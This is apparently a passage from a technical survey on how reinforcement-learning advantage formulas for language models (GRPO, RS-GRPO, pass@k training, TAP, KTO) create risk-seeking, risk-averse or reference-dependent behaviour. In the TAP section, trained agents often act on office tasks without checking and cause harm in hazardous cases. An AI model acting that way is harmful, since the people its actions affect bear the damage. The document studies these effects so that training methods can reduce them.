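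The predictions about effort don't transfer directly, because the policy faces no penalty for producing a better response unless the trainer penalizes length or computation. Economists don't agree on a simple rule even for people. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, found that when contestants choose their own risks, giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most effort across a wide range of cost functions.

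*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* advises contestants to maximize variability when they are in a weak position and minimize it when they are in a strong one, which resembles reference dependence. A policy could follow this advice only if its prompts showed the standings. If training instead compares responses with a fixed anchor much better than anything the policy can reliably produce, it rewards variability from the start, even without standings in the prompt.

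### When a response changes its groupmates' rewards

A trainer who ranks responses compares them on purpose. Subtracting the group mean can also unintentionally make responses compete, if the reward for one response depends on the others.

Rewards that depend on the rest of the group are common because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, and a trainer may counter this with a bonus for answers that differ from the others. The proof that baselines cancel doesn't cover this bonus, because it assumes that a response can't affect the others' rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* works out what happens when a response can affect them.

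For a response $o$, let $\text{own}(o)$ be the average reward it gets itself, over all the groupmates it might have. Let $\text{ext}(o)$ be the average total reward that its groupmates get when $o$ is in the group. The average leave-one-out advantage of $o$ is then

$$\text{own}(o) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(o)$$

Subtracting the full group mean only shrinks this by a constant factor. If rewards don't depend on the group, $\text{ext}(o)$ is the same for every response and cancels like any other baseline. Otherwise it stays in the average update with a weight of $-1/(G-1)$. Its weight would be +1 in the gradient of the group's total reward, and 0 in an update with no baseline or a baseline that doesn't depend on the group.

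The minus sign means that a response's score rises when its groupmates' rewards fall. Suppose a response in a group of eight lowers its own reward by 1 and each groupmate's reward by 2. The group loses 15 points in total, but the average of the other seven falls by 2, so the response's advantage over them rises by 1 and training makes it more common. Biologists call a similar effect spite. In a small population, natural selection can favour behaviour that harms the individual if it harms competitors more.

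None of this requires the model to have any hostile tendency. The model writes each response separately, and one affects another only through the trainer's formula. The paper argues that no trainer would want the minus sign. A trainer might want to credit each response for its effect on the whole group, or only for its own reward, but hardly for making the others worse.

### The diversity bonus that cancels out

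The simplest case is a group of two answers. Suppose each gets a reward for its quality, plus a bonus if the two differ. Either both get the bonus or neither does, so subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the bonus, whatever its size, and the policy trains on quality alone.

In larger groups, part of the bonus survives. A response that differs from the others gains a bonus itself, and it raises the others' bonuses by the same amount in total. The gradient of the group's total reward counts both gains, for a weight of 2. After subtracting the group mean, the weight is $1 - 1/(G-1)$. The share that remains is

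$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

which is 0 for a group of two, one third for a group of four and three sevenths for a group of eight. It never reaches one half. A trainer can compensate for a simple bonus by making it three times as large in groups of four, but no multiplier works in groups of two. A reward shared by the whole group disappears at every size. If all the responses get 1 whenever at least one of them is correct, for example, they all have the same reward and so an advantage of zero.

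Some methods multiply quality by difference instead of adding a bonus, and then a larger weight on diversity can backfire. With two responses of quality $q_1$ and $q_2$, a distance $d$ between them and a diversity weight $\lambda$, the advantage of the first is

$$\tfrac12\,(q_1 - q_2)\,(1 + \lambda d)$$

The distance only magnifies the gap in quality, so two equally good answers score zero whether they are different or identical. When one answer is better and the two are very different, training pushes the policy hard towards the better one. In training runs with groups of two, raising $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 2 made the responses less varied.

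The proposed repair, Team-GRPO, credits each response with what it adds to the group. If $R$ is the group's total reward and $R_{-i}$ is the total that the others would have earned as a group without response $i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = R - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R_{-i}$$

The second term doesn't depend on response $i$, so it works as an ordinary baseline, and its contribution to the gradient averages to zero. For most diversity rewards, the software already has the numbers needed to compute this term. Groups of two require a separate estimate, because removing response $i$ leaves only one response and nothing to compare it with.

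### Matching opinions and finding varied answers

One test used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. The model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen, had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. If 60% of people there choose one answer and 40% another, the model should ideally give those answers in the same proportions when asked repeatedly.

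Each response earned twice the share of survey respondents who gave that answer, minus the share of the other responses in its group that gave the same answer. The group's average reward is highest when the model's answers match the survey's distribution exactly. With groups of two, however, the penalty for agreeing is the same for both responses and cancels out, so the more popular answer always has the advantage.

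On a question with a 60–40 split, the formulas give the following shares for the majority answer once training settles.

| Method | Group of 2 | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the group mean | 100% | 80% | 73% | 70% |
| No baseline | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Team-GRPO | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Larger groups bring the method closer to training without a baseline, which still overstates the majority because it ignores the effect on groupmates.

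The trained models behaved much as predicted. The researchers measured the squared difference between the model's answers and the survey's on 510 questions that were not in the training data. Before training, the error was 0.20. After 200 steps with groups of two, it was 0.49 with GRPO, 0.13 without a baseline and 0.08 with Team-GRPO. On 97% of these questions, the GRPO model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. With groups of four and eight, GRPO's error was 0.18, hardly better than before training.

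These runs subtracted the group mean without dividing by the spread, so the division can't be the cause. Adding the division made little difference. The error was then 0.51 in groups of two and 0.21 in groups of four.

A second experiment used open-ended requests and a reward that multiplied quality by difference. Before training, ten responses to a prompt contained 4.3 distinct answers on average. Training in groups of two reduced this to 2.7 with GRPO and raised it slightly to 4.6 with Team-GRPO. Asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model gave 23 in seven out of ten attempts. But its first answer to a prompt was better on average, scoring 9.0 against 8.5 for Team-GRPO and 7.6 before training. GRPO is therefore the better choice for a trainer who wants one good answer and doesn't care about variety, although such a trainer would have no reason to include difference in the reward.

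### Rivalry or reference dependence

A response that scores well by beating its groupmates can be compared to an employee who is unhappy with 50,000 because colleagues earn 60,000. That employee might have either of two motives. The salary may feel like a loss next to the colleagues' pay, which is reference dependence. Or the company may promote whoever earns the most, in which case the motive is rivalry, which can drive even someone who has no feelings about gains and losses.

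Rivalry and loss aversion can also occur together. Ryvkin and Wu (2024) studied contests in which loss-averse people compete for rank-based prizes. They found that loss aversion increases effort if the prizes are fairly equal and otherwise reduces it. All of these contests involve rivalry, so the change in effort must come from loss aversion.

One way to separate rivalry from reference dependence is to change the groupmates' rewards while leaving a response's own possible outcomes alone. If the trainer subtracts the average of the others, and they all earn 10 points more, every option scores 10 points less, so the order of the options stays the same, whether they are safe or risky. This is rivalry without reference dependence, and the failure on survey questions was of this kind. The model learned to give the popular answer because the penalty for repeating it had cancelled out, but it didn't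 become more cautious or more reckless.

Scoring by rank gives a different result. When the others' usual reward rises from 3 to 5, the gamble between 0 and 6 goes from scoring worse than the sure 4 to scoring better. The comparison level changes which option training favours, as it changes which option people choose. This effect is limited in ordinary training, because making the whole task worse by a constant amount also lowers the groupmates' rewards.

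A trainer could turn the hidden reference point into a real one just by keeping old results for comparison. Suppose a trading agent's score is its chance of beating last year's profits. In a good year, a modest, reliable profit beats last year's, so the agent learns to choose safe strategies. In a year when every strategy earns less, reliable strategies fall short of last year's profits, and the same scoring rule favours risky strategies that have a small chance of beating them.

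## Advantages designed to seek or avoid risk

Most of the risk attitudes described so far were side effects of trainers' attempts to get steadier updates or fairer comparisons. Other trainers choose an advantage formula to make a policy seek or avoid risk, and their methods give a standard for judging the unintended risk attitudes.

### An exponential objective

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, introduced RS-GRPO, or Risk-Sensitive GRPO. For each prompt, the policy maximizes

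$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

instead of the average reward. The number $\beta$ sets the risk attitude. When it is close to zero, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $\beta$ grows, the result approaches the highest reward the policy can get, and as $\beta$ becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest. The advantage that follows from this objective is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}} - 1\right)$$

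It averages zero over the group, like GRPO's, but there is no division by the group's spread.

With $\beta = 1$, the safe option is worth 1 and the disaster option is worth $\log(0.9\,e^{2} + 0.1\,e^{-100})$, or about 1.9, so the policy prefers the disaster option. It does so for any $\beta$ above about 0.105. The possible loss of 100 hardly matters because $e^{-100}$ is practically zero, and a loss of a million would give the same result. The jackpot option is worth 97.7, so the policy chooses it when all three are available.

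This differs from the accidental effect of dividing by the group's spread, because GRPO with small groups neglects both good and bad rare outcomes, while RS-GRPO neglects only the bad ones. If seven responses in a group of eight take the safe option and one takes the jackpot option, the jackpot response has an average advantage of +0.16 under RS-GRPO with $\beta = 1$ and −2.1 under GRPO. When outcomes are independent, larger groups gradually stop GRPO from favoring the disaster option. They don't help with RS-GRPO, because the disaster option scores higher than the safe one on its objective.

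Adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies each exponential by $e^{\beta c}$. This factor cancels from the numerator and denominator, so every advantage stays the same. RS-GRPO therefore gives a policy a strong risk attitude but no reference point. But multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten, so a $\beta$ that is mild for rewards of 0 and 1 can be extreme for profits in the hundreds.

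### Finding better answers

Jiang's team worried that a language model starts reinforcement learning with strong tendencies, so training may reinforce a mediocre approach before the model has tried a better one. They wanted to address this problem, not to make a model that gambles. They illustrated it with a bandit problem with 100 actions, where the best action gave a reward of 1.0 but the policy started out concentrated on another that gave 0.6. The policy stayed at 0.6 with $\beta = 0$ and with positive values below 4, but reached 1.0 with $\beta$ of 4 or more.

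A smaller example shows why. Suppose a policy picks an action worth 0.6 with probability 0.9, one worth 0 with probability 0.09, and the best action, worth 1, with probability 0.01. The average reward is 0.55, so the 0.6 action has an advantage of 0.05 and the best action has an advantage of 0.45. But the average push on an action is its advantage times its probability, so the push on the 0.6 action is ten times larger, and the best action becomes less likely at first. With $\beta = 4$, the two advantages are 0.01 and 1.04, the pushes are about equal, and the best action becomes more likely.

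Jiang and colleagues proved that a large enough $\beta$ always makes the best action more likely in the next step, but that raising it further eventually slows learning. Given the convergence proofs for bandits, ordinary policy gradient would also reach the best action in theory, so "trapped" here means that it learns slowly.

Every action in this bandit gave a fixed reward, so none was risky. The best action is the same for every risk attitude, and the experiment measures only how fast training finds it.

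The same is true of the tests on language models, which used right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics. The researchers trained five models and tested them on six sets of competition problems. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The table gives averages over the six sets for three of the models, with $\beta = 2$.

| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | RS-GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@32 | RS-GRPO, pass@32 |
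|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7% | 30.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

When given several hundred attempts per problem, some models trained with GRPO did worse than they had before training. RS-GRPO avoided this for three of the models but not for Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B.

For a prompt that the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, the objective is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + p(e^{\beta}-1))$. This always increases with $p$, so on any single prompt the best policy is the same as for the plain average. But the objective changes how much weight each prompt gets, as GRPO's arcsine objective did. With $\beta = 2$, a small gain on a nearly impossible prompt counts 7.4 times as much as the same gain on a nearly certain one. The results are consistent with this weighting. Among problems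 from five of the sets, 8% were never solved under GRPO but sometimes solved under RS-GRPO, while 3% showed the reverse. Another 3% were always solved under GRPO but only usually solved under RS-GRPO, while 1% showed the reverse.

### Choosing which outcomes count

Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, developed a method that covers a whole family of risk attitudes. It draws $k$ rewards from the policy, sorts them from lowest to highest, and maximizes a weighted sum:

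$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, R_{(j:k)}\right]$$

Here $R_{(j:k)}$ is the $j$-th lowest of the $k$ rewards, and the trainer chooses the weights $\alpha_j$. Equal weights give the average. Putting all the weight on the highest reward gives best-of-$k$, putting it on the middle one gives the median, and spreading it over the lowest few gives a worst-tail objective that financial firms call conditional value at risk.

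The advantage of a response is the average value of the groups of $k$ that contain it minus the average value of those that don't. Suppose three responses earn 1, 2 and 5, and the objective is best-of-2. Both pairs containing the 5 have a maximum of 5 and the remaining pair has a maximum of 2, so the response that earned 5 gets an advantage of 3. The other two each get −1.5 despite their different rewards, because neither affects the maximum of a pair that contains the 5.

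Unlike the last section's method, which used evenly spaced ranks, this one uses ranks only to weight the rewards, and the rewards themselves stay in the sum. If the 5 were 500, its advantage would be 498. The table compares what each option in the running example is worth to a policy that always takes it.

| Objective | Safe | Disaster | Jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | −8.2 | 10 |
| Exponential, $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 1.9 | 97.7 |
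| Exponential, $\beta = -1$ | 1 | −97.7 | 0.1 |
| Best of 4 | 1 | 1.99 | 34.4 |
| Median | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of worst 20% | 1 | −49 | 0 |

The median ranks the options in the same order as GRPO with small groups, with disaster first and jackpot last, because an outcome that happens one time in ten has little effect on either method. Adding a constant to all the rewards raises every entry in a row by that constant, so none of these objectives has a reference point.

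For language models, Parmas and colleagues mostly tested a mild form of risk-seeking that averages the rewards of the best two of four responses. On five mathematics benchmarks, this method raised pass@256 over GRPO by 9.2 percentage points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It also raised pass@1 over pure best-of-4 by 5.7 and 1.8 points, respectively, probably because an average of two rewards is less noisy than a maximum.

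They also used the method to shorten answers. When they subtracted a length penalty from every reward and trained with GRPO, the model's answers became very short and poor. Applying the penalty only to the two longest of four responses, and the reward for correctness only to the best two, made the answers much shorter but kept them nearly as accurate. This combines optimism about correctness with pessimism about length, which would be hard to express as a single risk attitude.

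### Training for the best of several attempts

*Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) notes that best-of-$k$ is the same as pass@k when rewards are right-or-wrong. The best of $k$ attempts then earns 1 if any is correct and 0 otherwise.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, trained models directly on pass@k. The simplest version of their method splits the responses to a prompt into groups of $k$, gives each group the highest reward in it, and gives every member the group's advantage. A wrong answer can therefore get a positive advantage if its group contains a correct one. The choice of groups adds noise, so they derived a formula that averages over every possible group of $k$. When they applied the method to a model that had already had ordinary training, it kept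 improving pass@k, while pass@1 stayed the same or rose slightly.

The objective for a single prompt is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a small gain in $p$ has a weight of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. The table compares this with the weights from other methods.

| Chance of a correct answer | GRPO, very large group | RS-GRPO, $\beta = 2$ | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

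Training for pass@4 almost stops on prompts the model usually gets right. If 13 of 16 responses are correct, every group of four contains a correct answer, so all groups get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. Jiang and colleagues argue that this holds back pass@1. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Chen and colleagues' method scored higher than RS-GRPO on pass@32 (49.8% against 48.3%) but lower on pass@1 (26.3% against 28.6%).

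The two goals can also conflict. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of problem apart, and one method solves 60% of the problems while another solves the other 40%. Always using the first method maximizes pass@1, at 60%. Using the first method 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time maximizes pass@2, at 76%, but lowers pass@1 to 52%. Parmas and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when raising $k$ from 4 to 6 lowered pass@1 and raised pass@256.

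Best-of-$k$ is the right objective for someone who will sample $k$ answers, check them and keep the best. A wrong proof does no harm if a checker rejects it. But the owner of a trading agent can't discard the three worst of four trades, so an agent trained for best-of-4 would take risks that its owner has to pay for.

### Training for caution

A negative $\beta$ makes the exponential objective risk-averse. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used this objective to train agents that carry out office tasks with software tools. The requests were harmless, but in a small share of cases (12.4% on average in the main benchmark), a hidden hazard made it dangerous to act without checking first. Each check carried a small reward penalty, whether or not there was a hazard.

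Their method first standardizes the rewards as GRPO does, giving scores $z_i$, and then puts exponential weights on them, with $\beta = -2$:

$$A_i = 1 - G\,\frac{e^{\beta z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta z_j}}$$

The rewards are standardized first because the formula would otherwise penalize risk less as training goes on. As a policy's responses to a prompt grow more alike, the gaps between their rewards shrink, and over small gaps the exponential is almost a straight line.

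The table gives the percentage of hazardous cases in which the agent caused harm.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, penalties ×8 | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 99.7 | 94.3 | 66.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 99.0 | 95.9 | 56.9 |

TAP reduced harm in all three models, though harm remained common on this benchmark. On a second benchmark, Qwen3-8B stopped causing harm by asking for permission first. In most cases, the agents still finished nearly as many tasks as with GRPO.

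GRPO's preference for acting directly may not be a mistake here, because Dong and colleagues report that acting directly earned more on average than checking, which makes it unlike the disaster option. A trainer who wants the agent to check anyway must either be averse to risk or have set the penalty too low. The column with larger penalties is more worrying, because a trainer who noticed the problem would naturally try raising the penalties first, and multiplying them by eight hardly helped. This result is expected, since GRPO's advantages can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size.

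TAP inherits part of this weakness because it standardizes the rewards before applying the exponential. In a group of eight with one disaster response and seven safe ones, the disaster response's advantage is about +1.0 when its reward is 2 and −6.9 when its reward is −100. The average is +0.2, so even this risk-averse formula would make the disaster option more likely. In a group of 16 the average is −0.6, so the policy correctly avoids the disaster option. But a policy that already takes that option almost every time would keep doing so, because about a fifth of its groups of 16 contain no loss, and in those a lone safe response gets an advantage of −14.9.

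A trainer may not know in advance how cautious a model should be. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trained one model to follow a worst-tail objective at whatever level of caution the user selects. That model performed only slightly worse than separate models trained for each level.

### Counting losses double

The simplest way to imitate loss aversion is to multiply negative advantages by a factor greater than 1. Suppose a policy always takes a sure reward of 1, so the baseline is 1, and it then tries a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 2.4. The gamble has a higher average reward, 1.2. Its advantage is either +1.4 or −1, which averages +0.2, so training moves the policy towards it. If the trainer doubles negative advantages, the −1 becomes −2 and the average falls to −0.3. This is below the sure reward's advantage of 0, so the policy learns to reject the gamble.

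The cancellation proof no longer applies, because the doubling adds an amount that depends on how far the reward falls below the baseline. The baseline therefore affects which option training favors, and how it does so depends on whether the baseline moves with the outcomes.

If every outcome rises by 2, the group mean also rises by 2, so the policy still rejects the gamble. Doubling has made the policy risk-averse but not reference-dependent.

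When the baseline is the average of a whole batch, the other prompts can keep it at 1 even if the outcomes on this prompt change. If those outcomes rise by 2, the sure 3 scores 2 and the gamble between 2 and 4.4 scores 2.2 on average, so the policy gambles. It also gambles if the original outcomes fall by 3, because the sure option then scores −6 and the gamble scores −5.6 on average. The policy refuses the gamble only when its possible outcomes fall on both sides of the baseline. This is true reference dependence, and loss aversion produces the same pattern in people.

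Doubling negative advantages doesn't offset the effect of dividing by the group's spread. In a group of eight, the only response that risks disaster would have an average advantage of +1.9 instead of +2.1. Negative advantages would have to be multiplied by more than nine to make that average negative.

### Expectations as reference points

A method that Mihatsch and Neuneier published in 2002 uses the same asymmetry in a learner that estimates the value of each option. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

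$$V \leftarrow V + \eta_{\pm}\,(r - V)$$

where $V$ is the estimate for the chosen option, and the learning rate is $\eta_+$ after a pleasant surprise and $\eta_-$ after a disappointment. If $\eta_-$ is twice $\eta_+$, the estimate for an even chance of 0 or 2.4 settles where $2.4 - V = 2V$, which is 0.8. The learner therefore prefers a sure 1, just as the policy with doubled negative advantages does. Adding a constant to both outcomes raises the estimate by the same constant, so the learner has no fixed reference point either.

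*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* points out that this rule produces risk-sensitive behaviour but doesn't correspond exactly to an exponential objective. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) generalizes the rule by passing the surprise $r - V$ through a curve. With suitable curves, the learner reproduces patterns from prospect theory, including different attitudes to gains and losses. The model also fitted people's choices significantly better than the standard version.

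In all these methods, the comparison level is what the learner expects. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) proposed a similar economic theory of people in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, where the reference point is what a person recently expected to happen, assuming those expectations were realistic. In their model, a person cares about both the outcome itself and how it compares with the expectation. If the expectation was uncertain, the person compares the outcome with every possibility, so for someone who expected either $0 or $100, getting $50 feels like a gain compared with $0 and a loss compared with $100.

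In the simplest version, gains have a weight of $\eta$ and losses a weight of $\lambda\eta$. If $\lambda = 1$, the value of an option is

$$(1+\eta)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{outcome}] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{expected outcome}]$$

The second term is the same for every option, so it drops out of the comparison as a baseline does. Someone who weights gains and losses equally may be delighted or disappointed, but chooses as if there were no reference point. If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, losses carry an extra penalty that depends on both the option and the expectation, so the expectation no longer drops out.

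Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* gives the example of someone who can pay $55 for insurance against an even chance of having to pay $100. A person who expected to pay nothing treats both options as losses and, because of diminishing sensitivity, takes the chance. A person who expected to pay the $55 doesn't feel it as a loss. For them, going without insurance means an even chance of losing another $45 or saving $55, so they will buy the insurance if they weight losses twice as heavily as gains.

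They also consider decisions made so far ahead that the person comes to expect the gamble they chose. In the simple version, an even chance of 0 or 2.4 is then worth $1.2 - 0.6\,\eta(\lambda-1)$. With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, that is 0.6, so the person prefers a sure 1. Adding 2 to every outcome raises both values by 2, so the choice stays the same.

Loss aversion creates reference dependence only when the expectation lags behind the outcomes. A baseline computed from the current group never lags, so doubling negative advantages around the group mean makes the agent cautious at every level of reward.

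### Unequal weights when answers are right or wrong

With rewards of 1 and 0, unequal weights can't change which answer is best. Suppose the trainer multiplies positive advantages by $c$, with the prompt's success rate $p$ as the baseline and no division by the spread. A correct answer scores $c(1-p)$ and a wrong one scores $-p$. The average update is then

$$\big(c\,(1-p) + p\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

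The factor in front is positive, so the update still points towards a higher success rate, and only its size changes. With $c = 0.1$, the factor is 0.19 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.91 at $p = 0.9$, so hard prompts lose much of their weight.

In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, with the positive advantages either divided or multiplied by ten. Dividing them gave better pass@k than unmodified GRPO on all three test sets, and the lead grew with $k$. Multiplying them made the model's answers less varied and gave much worse pass@k than the other methods on two of the test sets when $k$ was above 16.

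Their explanation is that GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so in a simplified model, unsampled responses keep the same score relative to one another. If the sum is negative, each of them gets a small boost.

Dividing the positive advantages by ten amounts to using a smaller step size and a higher baseline. At $p = 0.5$, the ordinary advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and the division changes them to +0.05 and −0.5. Shrinking the original advantages to ±0.275 and then subtracting 0.225 gives the same result. The higher baseline discourages early commitment, as in Chung and colleagues' bandit problems. The method therefore keeps the policy trying new answers, although it looks like loss aversion. Multiplying the positive advantages is like using a low baseline and has the opposite effect.

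Late in training, however, the number of problems that the model never solved suddenly jumped. Yu and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers in which the model is very confident, because the boost is proportional to a response's probability and can outweigh the penalty.

Their final method, A-GRAE, therefore weakens the positive advantages only while the model is doing badly. In the mathematics experiments, it multiplies them by the batch's average reward or by 1, whichever is smaller. It also shifts the emphasis from easy prompts to hard ones as the model improves. Added to GRPO, it raised pass@1 on the MATH test set from 76.5% to 78.3%. On AIME 2025, a harder competition with 30 problems, pass@1 rose from 10.3% to 11.3%, and pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 56.7%, a difference of three problems.

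A-GRAE would behave differently with graded rewards, because its multiplier depends on the level of reward. Suppose a policy that always takes a sure 0.4 tries an even chance of 0 or 0.96, and the batch average is also 0.4. Before any division by the spread, the gamble's advantage is $0.4 \times 0.56$ if it wins and −0.4 if it loses. The average is about −0.09, so the policy learns to reject the gamble. If every reward in the batch rises by 0.6, the multiplier becomes 1, the average becomes +0.08, and the policy learns to accept it. A-GRAE therefore fails the shift test, but it would make the policy more cautious when rewards are low and bolder when they are high, the opposite of people who gamble when they are losing.

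### Uneven clipping

Many trainers who use PPO or GRPO now let one batch raise a response's probability by more than it can lower it, for example by up to 28% rather than 20%. Chen and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both did this. It treats positive and negative advantages differently, so we might expect it to act like unequal weights.

Uneven clipping has no effect on the first update on a batch, because no probability has changed yet. On later updates, the software stops reinforcing a response whose probability has risen by more than 28%, and stops penalizing one whose probability has fallen by more than 20%. These limits don't depend on the rewards, so uneven clipping can't create a reference point. When the baseline is the group mean, adding a constant to every reward leaves the updates unchanged.

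Limits on how far an update can change a response's probability could affect the policy's risk attitude if a trainer makes so many updates per batch that most responses reach a limit. A loss of 100 would then lower a response's probability by the same 20% as a loss of 1. In that extreme case, suppose a response earns a reward of 2, which is above the baseline, nine times in ten and ends in disaster the tenth time. Its probability would rise 28% nine times and fall 20% the tenth, an average gain of 23%. With equal limits of 20%, the average gain would still be 16%. Most of the problem therefore comes from having limits at all, and making them uneven adds a little. Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting experiments suggest that the effect is small in practice, though they did not test uneven limits.

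## Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a loss function with a reference point

Doubling negative advantages uses one part of prospect theory. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses the reference point and the S-shaped curve. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed it to train language models on single responses that someone has marked desirable or undesirable, for example with a thumbs-up button. These labels are easier to collect than the pairs needed for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from one preferred and one rejected response to the same prompt. Both methods usually train on a fixed set of responses, so there is no group of responses from which to compute a baseline.

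The curve in KTO describes how a person judges the model's responses, not how the model chooses between gambles. A model trained with KTO therefore may not treat gains and losses as people do, despite what the name suggests.

### The loss, term by term

KTO starts from an implied reward, which measures how much likelier a response $o$ to prompt $q$ has become since training began:

$$\ell(o) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)}$$

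Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss for one example is then

$$\begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\ell(o) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } o \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell(o))\big)\big] & \text{if } o \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. It replaces prospect theory's power curve, which made training numerically unstable. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ apply to desirable and undesirable examples, respectively.

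The reference point $z_0$ is the average implied reward of the responses the current policy would write, which equals the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference model. Because sampling new responses to measure it would be slow, the software pairs each prompt with the response to a different prompt in the same small batch, averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative. It treats $z_0$ as a constant when computing the gradient.

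Before the first update the two models are identical, so every example lies at the reference point. As the policy changes, $z_0$ can rise, and a response can fall below it without becoming less likely.

### Examples far from the reference point stop teaching

Let $u = \beta(\ell(o) - z_0)$ be the scaled distance from the reference point. The gradient for a desirable example raises the probability of the response with a strength proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$. The gradient for an undesirable example has the same formula with the opposite sign. The table compares KTO's strength for a desirable response with the strength that DPO's curve, $\log \sigma(u)$, would give for the same response.

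| Scaled distance from the reference point | KTO | DPO's curve |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Both losses have almost no gradient once a good response has become much likelier. When a supposedly good response has become much less likely, DPO's gradient is at its largest, while KTO's is close to zero. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, a scaled distance of 4 means an implied reward 40 above or below the reference point. If the reference point is zero, a 200-token response reaches an implied reward of 40 when each token becomes about 22% likelier on average.

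Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a desirable example far below the reference point may be mislabeled, in which case ignoring it helps. But it may also be a hard example that the model needs to learn, and KTO can underfit by ignoring it.

The label alone determines whether an example pushes its response up or down. The reference point determines only how hard.

### Whose gains and losses?

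Prospect theory applies the curve to outcomes that a person might or might not get, whereas KTO applies it to a log-probability ratio, which is a known number for each response. A response below the reference point is a "loss" only in the sense that training has lowered its probability, or has raised it by a smaller factor than it has for the policy's typical response. If the response is labeled desirable, the update makes it more likely, but the loss function doesn't make the policy more risk-seeking.

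The curve affects how training distributes progress across examples. Suppose two desirable responses both lie at a scaled distance of −4. Raising one of them to the reference point gives a total value of 0.52, while raising both halfway gives only 0.24. Above the reference point, dividing progress evenly between the two gives more value. The same arithmetic makes people gamble with losses and play safe with gains, but here it applies to shares of the training data instead of chances. Under GRPO's arcsine curve, total value similarly depends on how success is spread over prompts.

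A policy trained with KTO could still become reference-dependent through its labels. Suppose a grader marks every payoff above 0.5 as desirable. The safe option always gets a desirable label and the disaster option gets one 90% of the time. If the data contain both equally often, the weights are equal and the policy starts evenly split, it settles on the safe option about 56% of the time. It doesn't go further because both options mostly get desirable labels, so training pushes both up. If we subtract 1 from every payoff, the safe option pays 0 and always gets an undesirable label, while the disaster option still gets a desirable one 90% of the time. Training then moves the policy almost entirely to the disaster option, however large the rare loss is.

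This fails the shift test, but the reference point that causes the failure is the grader's threshold of 0.5, not $z_0$. An ordinary policy gradient with a reward of 1 for desirable outcomes and 0 for undesirable ones would produce the same switch. If the labels come from comparing pairs of outcomes, there is no fixed threshold, and the policy prefers the disaster option at every payoff level, as it does when a trainer scores responses by rank.

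### The argument for human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that some training methods work well partly because they reflect how people value things. This is a claim about people, not about the model's own attitude to risk. They call a loss "human-aware" if it compares each implied reward with a reference point, applies a function that never decreases to the difference, and averages the results with a positive or negative weight on each example. They prove that DPO, which takes its reference point from the rejected response, and PPO's clipped objective both meet this definition.

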